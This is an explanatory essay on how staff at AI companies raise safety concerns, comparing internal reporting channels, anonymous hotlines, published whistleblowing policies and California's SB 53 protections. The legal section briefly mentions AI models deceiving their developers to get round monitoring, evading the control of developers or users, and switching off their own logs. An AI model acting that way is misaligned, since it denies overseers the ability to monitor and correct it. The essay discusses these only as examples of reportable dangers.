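# Raising AI Safety Concerns Inside AI Companies: Channels, Records and the Duties of Managers

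## What does it mean to raise a safety concern inside an AI company?

An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that a model, product or process could harm users, third parties or society, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. These concerns come up in ordinary work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build the most capable AI systems. A researcher might find that a new model gives usable advice on breaking into a computer network. Someone in a launch review, the meeting where the company decides whether a product is ready for release, might doubt that a safeguard will hold once millions of people use the product. Usually the team discusses the concern and decides whether to change anything.

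Workplace researchers call this kind of speaking up *employee voice* and its opposite *silence*. Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence* summarises a review of the field by the management scholar Elizabeth Morrison, who limits voice to informal, voluntary communication with someone higher up that aims at an improvement. Her definition excludes talk among peers and calls to a regulator. *Escalation* means taking a concern to someone with more authority when raising it at the current level has not settled it.

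*Whistleblowing* is a broader term than most people suppose. The standard research definition, which Janet Near and Marcia Miceli wrote in 1985, covers anyone in an organisation who discloses "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" to a person or body, inside or outside the organisation, that may be able to act. So an engineer who writes to a vice-president about a falsified test result is already a whistleblower under this definition.

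### The usual path

A concern at an AI company usually starts as a remark to a colleague, often a question about whether a result looks odd. The employee then talks to their manager, and after that writes a memo to the manager or someone more senior. These are the normal channels, along with team meetings and design reviews. If they fail, the employee can turn to a formal channel outside the reporting line, such as a compliance team or an anonymous hotline, and from there the matter may reach the board. The last step is to go to an outside body, such as a regulator, a legislator or a newspaper. People skip steps, and quite often they go back to a manager who has already turned them down.

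Nobody has published figures for how many concerns at AI companies reach each stage of this path. The closest figures come from Britain, where Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, coded the case notes of an independent advice line for workers who had seen wrongdoing. They found 868 cases in which the caller had raised the concern with someone. On the first attempt, 52% went to their line manager and 22% to higher management. On the second, the line manager's share fell to 14% and higher management's rose to 33%. More than half of the callers raised the concern at least twice. Of the 1,516 attempts, 80.7% stayed inside the organisation, and callers generally made two or even three internal attempts before an external one, if they ever made one.

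The exact proportions in this sample probably do not carry over to an AI laboratory. The cases date from 2009 and 2010, 29% of the callers worked in health or social care and only 1.2% in science and technology, and people whose manager fixed the problem had no reason to ring an advice line. The order of the steps has better support. An Australian study of public-sector workers, which Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite, found that 97% of reports began internally and 90% never went outside the organisation. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, looked at six cases of named people at AI and large technology companies and found that all six tried internal channels first. But those six are known because they later went public, so they are poor evidence of how often an internal attempt succeeds.

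A manager has usually heard a concern before the employee takes it to a hotline or compliance team. Vandekerckhove and Phillips therefore advise the people who run such channels to assume that others will know who made the report, even if the policy offers confidentiality. They also draw on an earlier American study, in which Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe interviewed more than 200 whistleblowers. Many had become whistleblowers almost by accident. They told their line manager, then senior management, each time expecting someone to fix the problem. Management's attempts to discredit or punish them turned them from worried employees into determined opponents. If that pattern holds more widely, the first two conversations strongly affect what the employee does next, though neither party is likely to think of them as whistleblowing.

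### Misconduct concerns and safety concerns

A misconduct concern is a report that someone has broken the law or a company policy. For example, an engineer might report seeing a colleague bypass an access control and copy confidential files to a personal laptop. There is a rule against this, so an investigator can establish the facts and then say whether the colleague broke it.

Now suppose a researcher believes that the filters on a new model will not stop a determined user from getting help with a cyberattack. The researcher's colleagues have looked at the same test results and think the filters are good enough. This is an AI safety concern, even though everyone has followed the procedures and there is no misconduct to investigate.

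Other cases fall between them. For example, a team might normally spend three weeks testing whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. Then a competitor announces a release, the company moves its launch date forward, and a director decides to skip the test because the previous model passed it. Neither the law nor company policy required the test, so a tester who objects cannot point to a violation, yet the company is about to release a product it knows less about than usual. AIWI records similar anonymous accounts from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the safety evaluation of its flagship models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions of the models than the ones it released.

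Small changes in the facts can change how the case is classified. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists noncompliance with the company's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks, as an example of a safety concern, but lists *intentional* violations of company policy on safe development as misconduct. If the framework had required the skipped test, the classification would depend on what the director knew and intended, which the tester may be unable to find out. Even a clear breach of a company's own rules may not break the law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that releasing a model without the steps required by the company's safety policy may violate no existing law, though the report predates California's frontier AI law.

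Safety concerns are hard to settle, most visibly because the conduct in question may be lawful, but also because the evidence is technical and incomplete, so competent people read it differently. OpenAI calls the evaluation of such concerns "high context" work and prefers that staff raise them in ordinary research and launch discussions. This is reasonable, since a compliance officer cannot judge a disputed capability test alone, but it sends the employee back to the people who have already disagreed.

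A report of fraud is useful because it gives someone in authority a fact they lacked, but in a safety dispute the decision-makers may already have every fact. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees warned executives in 2026 that the company was not doing enough about the security of its models. The executives answered that testing had to go as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule. On that account, they disagreed about how much a known weakness mattered against a deadline. A hotline that only passes information upward does little to settle such a disagreement. For this purpose, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project (2025)*, a paper on how a government might run a project to build human-level AI, recommends a dissent channel that has to resolve concerns as well as receive them.

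The difference also affects how to measure success. Whistleblowing research usually counts a report as effective if the wrongdoing stops within a reasonable time, but a safety concern may not involve any wrongdoing. If the company hears the concern fairly, gives a written reason for going ahead with a launch and adds a monitoring step, that could be a good outcome even if the employee who raised the concern still thinks the decision was wrong.

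### Why insiders see the risks first

Companies train and test a model, and often use it themselves, before releasing it to the public. During that time, only staff and any outside testers the company lets in can observe its behaviour. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* says that emerging risks "will first be known to technical teams working directly with models." In November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were worried that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of a report by the news site Axios. Because those models were internal, outsiders could not have assessed them.

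Staff can raise a concern internally years before a public account of it appears. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that some OpenAI staff raised concerns internally about security practices before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter.

The first person to see a risk may misjudge it. A tester sees one set of results and may not know that another team has built a safeguard against the problem. Vandekerckhove and Phillips could not tell which of their callers were mistaken, and this is even harder to tell with AI concerns, because many of the feared harms have not happened and may never happen. The possibility of being wrong is a reason to raise a concern early with someone who knows more, rather than keep quiet.

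### Employment at will and retaliation

Most of the large American AI companies have their headquarters in California, where Section 2922 of the California Labor Code lets either side end a job of no fixed term by giving notice to the other. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, this arrangement, called employment at will, is the presumption in every US state except Montana, and it lets an employer dismiss someone for any reason that is not illegal, or for no reason, and change pay and benefits without notice. Most other countries allow dismissal only for cause, so two members of one team, one in San Francisco and one in Europe, can face quite different risks when they raise the same concern.

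Statutes and court decisions make it illegal to dismiss someone for certain reasons, often including reporting a crime. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that California already protects private employees who report a violation of law, even if they report it only internally. The misconduct concern about the copied files may well be protected under that law, if the copying broke a law. The concern about the skipped test is less likely to be protected, because most states that recognise a general "public policy" exception to at-will employment base that policy on a constitution or a statute, and no statute mentions the test. Even an employee with a good claim has to show that the report led to the dismissal, and NCSL warns that the exceptions are hard to prove.

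*Retaliation* means harming someone because they raised a concern, and dismissal is only its most obvious form. Vandekerckhove and Phillips sorted what their callers described into informal treatment such as ostracism and closer monitoring, blocked access to information or training, formal measures such as demotion or suspension, and dismissal. OpenAI's definition also includes deliberately isolating a person, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Companies need an exclusion like this because raising a concern should not make an employee immune from criticism. But many disputes will be about whether the exclusion applies, since a cool performance review two months after an employee sends a memo raising a concern can be either honest feedback or punishment, and the wording of the review may not show which.

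### The "Right to Warn" letter

For years, safety concerns stayed largely inside AI companies. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

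The signatories argued that AI companies hold a great deal of private information about the risks of their systems, have financial reasons to avoid oversight, and owe governments only weak duties to share what they know. Until effective oversight exists, they wrote, hardly anyone except the people who work or have worked at these companies can make them answer to the public, and yet confidentiality agreements let those people complain only to the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much, because it concentrates on illegal acts and many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked the companies for four commitments:

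1. to make no agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by blocking vested financial benefits;
2. to set up a verifiably anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
3. to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also speak publicly so long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

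With the fourth commitment, the signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it before going public. Press accounts can easily omit this concession.

The first commitment followed a recent dispute at OpenAI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, left the company and risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. California has since enacted protections for some AI employees, and members of Congress have proposed federal ones, which had not been enacted as of August 2026. It is uncertain how much the letter contributed to these efforts. AIWI credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing both but says the direct link is unknown.

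### Preparing before a dispute

The letter's four commitments, except the call for open criticism, deal with concerns that have already left the team. Preparation covers the earlier stage, when a concern is still a disagreement about work. For an employee, it means learning which channels exist and what the law protects, discussing the concern early, and keeping a contemporaneous record (a dated note made when something happened). For a manager, it means knowing how to respond to a concern and where to pass it on. A team can prepare by making objections a routine part of its reviews, so that raising one doesn't take courage.

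Few people seem to do much of this. Only 5% of the callers in the British study rang the advice line before raising their concern with anyone; 38% rang after one attempt and 39% after two. At AI companies, part of the reason may be that people don't know how to report a concern. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews in which many insiders did not know, understand or trust the internal reporting system, and one found it uncomfortable even to ask about it. The appeal is meant to press for change, and its interviewees may not be typical, but the discomfort is plausible because asking how to report something can look like the first step in reporting it.

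How early to prepare is debatable. AIWI urges insiders to get legal advice before raising anything, even internally. That is sensible for someone who suspects a crime or has signed a restrictive agreement. It would be a mistake to do this for every doubt about a test result, since most such doubts need a colleague's opinion, and an employee who waits for a lawyer may miss the launch review. Employees can read the company's policy during a quiet week, which takes little time and doesn't commit them to anything.

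Managers have at least as much reason to prepare. In a survey of employees across industries, Gallup found that 23% had seen or known of unethical behaviour, 43% of those had reported it, and half of the reports went to the employee's own manager. Among reasons for silence, 22% thought nothing would happen and 20% feared retaliation. Both reasons depend partly on how employees have seen their managers handle earlier, smaller complaints. The survey did not cover disputed safety judgements, where an employee is less certain and perhaps has more cause to hesitate.

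## What channels do AI companies offer, and what happens to a report?

An employee whose manager has not resolved a concern can take it to a formal channel. Most of the large AI companies have one, but only OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough for an outsider to know how a report is handled at each step, and Anthropic has done so for only one kind of report.

OpenAI was the first to publish a policy on raising concerns, in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a news article from late 2025, links the timing to a public row that July over agreements that appeared to make staff ask permission before talking to regulators. The three-page policy treated AI safety as a reportable matter only where someone had broken a law, a regulation or a company policy (OpenAI, 2024). It classed worries about a launch that broke no rule as concerns about "business or policy decisions",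 which OpenAI sent to the team already in charge of the subject. The current policy, dated 12 January 2026, is 13 pages long and gives safety concerns a separate route.

### A misconduct report at OpenAI

Take the engineer who saw a colleague copy confidential files to a personal laptop. Under OpenAI's 2026 policy the engineer can tell a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal or the security investigators, or use the Integrity Line, a hotline that takes spoken and written reports and accepts anonymous ones. What follows is a fairly standard corporate investigation:

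1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and then assigns the report to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. If the allegation is serious, it may also notify the Audit Committee of the board.
3. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or a policy.
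4. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then agrees the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager".
5. The engineer gets an update within 30 days of the original report, barring extenuating circumstances, and hears when OpenAI has resolved the matter.
6. For certain kinds of report, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes, to ask about retaliation.

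The last two promises are easy to overestimate. The 30-day limit applies to an update, which could be that the investigation is still going on. The later check is optional, and OpenAI's examples of when it might happen are reports of retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace, so the engineer who reported the copied files may never get one. The check may also come too early to catch retaliation, since a manager could punish someone through an annual performance review more than 45 days after an investigation ends. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on their safety practices, sets a standard of twelve months of active monitoring, and all nine companies scored zero on it.

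### A safety concern at OpenAI

The tester whose director skipped the biological weapons test has no misconduct to report, because no rule required the test. But the tester can raise it as a safety concern with Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

Compliance then reviews the concern with subject-matter experts to determine whether "the right decision makers" have made or are making the decision "based on sufficient information". This is a narrower question than whether the launch is safe. If the director had authority to skip the test and everyone responsible for the launch knew it had been skipped, Compliance can conclude that the appropriate people took part in a business decision and close the matter, even if the experts would have run the test themselves. But if the executive who approved the launch believed that the team had run the test as usual, the decision rested on a false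 belief, and Compliance should send it back to the executive.

Compliance can send the report to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The Safety Advisory Group is an internal body that advises OpenAI's leaders on severe risks. Those leaders can override the group, so they could reject a tester's concern even if the tester had persuaded the group. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove this power.

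OpenAI states that this process "is not considered a formal investigation", and there are decent reasons for that. A director who made a defensible decision under time pressure shouldn't have to answer an accusation, and staff will probably raise more doubts if doing so doesn't put a colleague under investigation. OpenAI also warns that good-faith disagreement may leave some employees unsatisfied, as can happen in any honest process for settling technical disputes.

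But the tester gives up a good deal in exchange. The deadlines for acknowledgement and updates appear only in the misconduct procedure. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises to let the employee know when the review has concluded and sets no date. If the launch is nine days away and the review takes three weeks, the answer will come too late, and nothing in the policy holds the launch in the meantime. (In its answers to the Institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI said that its policy provides for acknowledgement within 7 days and updates within 30. It did not mention that the text sets these limits for misconduct alone.)

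The policy also doesn't specify who the experts are, or whether they must be independent of the team that made the decision. At a company with a small biological testing group, the people best able to judge the tester's concern may well work for the director.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's assessment

AIWI had already reviewed the 2024 policy with a group of whistleblowing scholars and lawyers and had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is a preliminary check of the new text against them. By AIWI's count, OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of the 13, including 3 of the 5 that AIWI considered critical. Those three were the separate category for safety concerns, the timelines, and a stronger Compliance team, which reduces the role of the company's lawyers. OpenAI says it had started the revision before AIWI's findings arrived,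 so it is unclear how much they influenced it. I would give the timelines less credit than AIWI does, given which reports they cover.

AIWI found these gaps:

- There is no appeal. An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee, so Compliance in effect decides which safety concerns the board sees.
- OpenAI does not explain how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives. This matters most when a report concerns one of them.
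- The promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable. An internal policy creates no legal right unless it says so, and American employment contracts usually preserve the company's freedom to dismiss at will. If OpenAI broke its promise, the employee might have to rely on whatever a statute provides.
- OpenAI gives no performance data, and does not say whether it monitors how well the system works.

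AIWI also noted that the policy omits some things that California's frontier AI law requires, such as monthly updates to the person who reported.

This assessment covered only a document, and OpenAI may do more or less in practice than it has written down. Its practice is in dispute. In October 2026, three dismissed employees said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

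AIWI also warns that raising a concern internally may itself increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research in which people who had reported internally made up more than 90% of the retaliation cases against companies under federal law. This is weak evidence, because most people report internally first and would therefore make up most of the retaliation cases even if the choice of channel made no difference. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that people had gone to their company first in 75% of successful cases at the US securities regulator, and the Australian study of public-sector workers found an even higher share. The warning would need support from retaliation rates for each channel, which AIWI doesn't give.

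### Anthropic's noncompliance process

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has published a detailed procedure for the anonymous channel, but not its broader internal whistleblowing policy, which covers breaches of the law and of other company rules.

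The main commitments are in the 2026 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Staff can report a possible breach anonymously or under their own name. Anthropic offers more than one recipient, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It does so because the officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, also approves decisions to develop and deploy models, and so may have approved what the employee is reporting. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. In December 2025, according to AIWI, such reports went to Anthropic's president. The newer wording is better, but it still allows the board member to be an executive.

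Anthropic then promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and document the report and the findings. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, "whether substantiated or not". The company promptly tells the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and may also tell the public. Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI here. If management rejects several reports about the same team in one quarter, the board can at least see how many there were.

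However, Anthropic promises less to the employee who makes the report. It sets no deadline for acknowledging a report or explaining the outcome. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic scored zero on both points and OpenAI scored full marks.

Anthropic's channel is for reporting violations of its policy, so an investigator can determine whether the company followed it. That is a clearer result than an OpenAI safety review can give. But if the policy never required the biological test, the tester has no violation to report and has to use the suggestion forum or the normal channels. Employees often won't know whether there was a violation. In March 2026, Anthropic announced a way for them to inquire informally about possible violations, which should help because the tester can ask whether the policy required the test without accusing anyone (Anthropic, 2026).

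The scope of the channel changes whenever the policy does. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised it for retreating from earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the rewrite, but staff can no longer report a company for breaking a commitment it has dropped.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

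The Future of Life Institute scores each company's whistleblowing arrangements on 29 items, from 0 to 10, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The table shows the averages from its summer 2026 index, for which it collected evidence until 3 June 2026, and from its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| Company | What outsiders can read | Score, late 2025 | Score, summer 2026 |
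|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | Code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | A short statement | 1.0 | 1.0 |

I wouldn't read much into small differences in the scores, because the Institute gives zero where it has no information, so a company can improve its score by answering more questions. Meta answered the 2026 survey but is not listed among the companies that answered the previous one, which probably explains much of its rise. At least one score looks wrong. OpenAI got zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although its January 2026 policy describes it.

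Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google says that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies cover the rest. In the Future of Life Institute's late 2025 survey, Google chose the most generous timetable among the possible answers: acknowledgement within 7 days, updates within 30, an outcome within 90, and a right to go to the company's leaders or a regulator if it misses those deadlines. If that is accurate, Google's staff have firmer promises than OpenAI's staff. Yet in summer 2026 the Institute gave Google 0 out of 10 for acknowledgement within a week and 2 out of 10 for feedback within three months. An outsider can't reconcile Google's answer with these scores without seeing the internal policies.

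Meta has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, which is available to staff but not to the public. It told the Institute in 2026 that it was also developing a protocol for AI risks. Employees could use it to report, anonymously if they chose, breaches of Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These reports would all go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. These recipients should understand a technical concern, but they may also have made the decision that the employee is complaining about. Meta's description includes no recipient on the board.

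xAI has the narrowest policy of the five, to judge by its survey answers from late 2025. Asked which concerns its policy explicitly covered, it selected only violations of applicable laws and regulations. The tester in the skipped-test case would have nothing to report. xAI said that it allows anonymous reports but specifies no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity, and that it sets no timelines. It did not answer the 2026 survey, so this may have changed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), neither xAI nor Meta had explained why it kept its policy private.

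The Institute doesn't grade Microsoft, but it names the company, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as an example of a large company that is open about its internal whistleblowing system and publishes annual statistics. Most reports at a company of Microsoft's size will concern ordinary workplace misconduct, however, so unless the statistics count AI safety concerns separately, readers can learn little from them about what happens to those concerns.

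### Does anyone publish the results?

As far as the Institute's evidence to June 2026 shows, none of the AI companies in the table publishes how many reports it receives and what came of them. The index also covers three Chinese developers and the French company Mistral, and all nine companies in it scored zero for tracking how well their reporting systems work.

AIWI has campaigned on this since July 2025, with more than 35 signatories. *AI Companies*, its open call to the industry, distinguishes publishing a policy, which it treats as the minimum, from publishing evidence of how the policy works: the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation, the share of reporters who later left, and what staff know and think about the system. OpenAI has met the first standard and Anthropic has partly met it, but neither has met the second.

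The campaign has a strong case on the first standard. A procedure for handling complaints contains no trade secrets, and companies such as the chip-equipment maker ASML publish theirs. Publication also lets employees read the policy without anyone knowing. One former insider told AIWI that a manager would automatically hear about it if an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. This is a single account, but at such a company, a public document would be the only discreet way to learn the rules.

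AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he declined to name, had answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Alphabet and Meta did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

Publishing outcomes is harder to do well. A company that reports three concerns in a year may have few problems, or its staff may not trust the hotline, a point AIWI itself makes. For safety concerns, I think the most useful figures would be how many reviews changed a decision and how many reached the board. Small numbers could expose individual reporters, but a company could deal with that by combining several years' figures or giving ranges.

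Anthropic, at least, must already have much of the data needed to publish statistics on its whistleblowing channel, because its board is supposed to receive quarterly updates. AIWI says that Anthropic once informally shared some information about the channel's use during a review with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. AIWI also cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, slightly more than half of which publish statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports.

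### How an anonymous hotline works

An anonymous two-way hotline is usually a website, often with a telephone line, that an outside vendor runs for the company. Anthropic, for example, uses NAVEX. The employee opens the site, preferably on a personal device, and describes the concern. The system issues a case number or password. The company can post questions to the case, and the employee logs back in to answer them, so they can correspond for weeks without the company learning who the employee is.

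This is much better than an anonymous letter, since an investigator nearly always needs to ask something. But the employee must keep the password and check for messages. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague, and an employee who never logs back in can't fill in the details.

OpenAI says it has no access to the metadata (the technical traces of who sent a message) from its Integrity Line, but the content of a report may still identify the sender. Suppose only the director, the tester and one colleague know that the director skipped the biological test. Any report of it must come from the tester or the colleague, and if the colleague approved of the decision, the director will know it was the tester. The investigator can't easily avoid this, because checking the story means asking the director about it. The tester is even easier to identify after objecting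 in a meeting, as most people do before they try a hotline.

To reduce the risk of being identified, the tester might wait, if the launch date allows, until the test results are due and more people notice that they are missing. The report could point to a document that forty people can open, such as the launch checklist with the test missing, and leave out the conversation that only three people heard. Because the line allows two-way communication, the tester can also describe the problem in general terms and ask who will see the details before deciding whether to give them. If none of this is possible, the tester should assume that the director will work out who made the report. Reporting openly may then be better, because someone who stays anonymous can find it harder to show later that a punishment was a response to the report.

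A company can also limit the damage by restricting what it passes on. In the European appendix to its policy, OpenAI promises not to reveal, beyond authorised staff, any information from which someone could "directly or indirectly" deduce a reporter's identity, unless the reporter consents or the law requires it. This is the right rule when the details of a report could identify who made it, but employees in San Francisco have only a general promise that information will be shared with those who need to know. They may also have lost a protection. In 2024 OpenAI expressly prohibited its personnel from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. In the main text of its 2026 policy, it promises to respect a reporter's anonymity but doesn't repeat the prohibition.

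### Internal audit and ethics boards as contact points

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the person who first receives a formal report normally works under the company's executives. Researchers in AI governance have proposed two alternatives. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett suggests that whistleblowers could go to internal audit, a team that checks a company's risk management and reports directly to the board. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier suggest that whistleblowers could go to an ethics board.

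Internal audit seems well suited to investigating a claim that the company has broken its own safety framework. Auditors know how to compare what people did with what a document required, and executives cannot easily stop them from telling the board. They are less suited to a dispute about whether a model's filters are good enough, because they would need to borrow experts from the teams they audit. Internal audit would be a natural choice to check whether the hotline works, but it could hardly do that impartially if it also ran the hotline.

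An ethics board could include people who can judge the filters, but it has practical weaknesses. Outside members meet occasionally, know only what the company shows them, and may have power only to advise. If the tester has nine days, a quarterly board won't help much unless one member can take urgent calls and has the authority to ask for a delay.

Because AI companies don't publish outcomes, nobody can yet compare either arrangement with a compliance team. A more modest step would be to let employees write directly to an existing board committee. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that its staff can submit reports to a board member or board committee. But the board isn't listed in the policy that staff would consult, which gives seven places to take a misconduct concern and two for escalating a safety concern.

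## Which rules protect someone who speaks up only internally?

If a company breaks its own promise not to retaliate, the employee usually has to rely on a statute. In California, telling a manager can be enough to gain legal protection, but for most staff the report has to be about something they reasonably believe is illegal. The state's newer AI law also protects reports of dangers that break no law, but only if the reports come from safety staff and concern one of a short list of catastrophes.

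### Who can use SB 53, and for which dangers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its whistleblower rules protect a *covered employee*, which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

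Critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) if it leads to injury or property damage, and a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The tester from the earlier example, whose director skipped the biological weapons test, should qualify as a covered employee, as should a security engineer who guards the weights and the managers of both. A product engineer who notices the missing test probably doesn't qualify, and the definition doesn't mention contractors.

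The danger must also be large. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
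- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This leaves out a lot of what safety staff worry about. A chatbot that encourages self-harm might injure hundreds of teenagers, but in separate incidents. SB 53 probably also doesn't cover the concern of the researcher who doubted that a model's filters would stop a determined user from getting help with a cyberattack. A cyberattack counts only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here a human is directing it. The Act also excludes risks from information already available elsewhere in much the same form.

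### Is telling a manager enough?

The Act protects a covered employee who speaks up only internally, if the disclosure goes to a person with authority over the employee or to another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also protects disclosures to the state Attorney General or a federal authority. A message from the tester to the director therefore qualifies even if it goes no further. The Act doesn't require a written report or any particular wording.

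A remark to a colleague with no such authority doesn't qualify. A report to Compliance may not qualify either, because the recipient must be someone with authority over the employee or another *covered* employee, and a compliance officer may not be responsible for catastrophic risks. Copying in a manager should avoid that problem.

The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows either that a catastrophic risk is putting the public's health or safety in danger, in a way that is both specific and substantial, or that the company has violated SB 53's own rules for developers. The second ground may prove more useful. A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A breach of that framework might have broken no law before SB 53, but it now violates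 state law and carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

Employees can also report a company for making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or for failing to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

### What developers have to provide

Every frontier developer must give covered employees clear notice of their rights. It can post a notice in the workplace, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and get an acknowledgement. A company using the second method has to decide who is covered before it sends the notices, so receiving one is a good indication that the company considers the employee covered. An employee who doesn't receive one can ask why before there is any dispute.

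Large developers have further duties:

- They must offer a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously.
- They must update the person who made the report every month on the status of the investigation and what the company has done in response.
- They must share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

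The monthly update is better than a promise to reply eventually, though OpenAI's published policy doesn't mention it. The update would do little for a tester with nine days until launch. SB 53 doesn't require the company to delay a release while it investigates a report, and it sets no deadline for the investigation.

An employee may use the anonymous process on a good-faith belief, but the ban on retaliation protects only employees who have reasonable cause for their belief. Someone whose sincere belief isn't supported by the evidence could be entitled to use the channel and still lose a retaliation case. It is therefore worth including the evidence in the report, even when the recipient already knows it.

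The million-dollar penalty covers the publishing and reporting duties and compliance with the framework, but not a failure to set up the anonymous channel. SB 53 relies mainly on lawsuits by employees to enforce its whistleblower rules, and employees who win can recover legal fees. Employees can also ask a court for a temporary order, for example to stop a dismissal while the case goes on. The judge must then consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from using their rights.

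From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about the covered-employee reports the office has reviewed. This information won't include concerns that stayed inside the company.

### The late amendments

According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence models*, the Assembly amended SB 53 on 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before it became law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet as opposed unless the bill was amended, and Anthropic as a supporter.

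The criticism has merit because people outside the safety team also see safety problems. An infrastructure engineer may notice that a model has been switching off its own logs. If monitoring the model isn't part of that engineer's job, SB 53 may not protect them, and they can't easily tell in advance whether it will.

SB 53 expressly leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for people its own protections do not cover, including for reports that a developer has violated SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a breach of the developer's published framework is therefore still protected. Luskin (2025), who criticises the Act in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also credits it with recognising the need for a secure channel, protecting internal reports and requiring notice of employees' rights.

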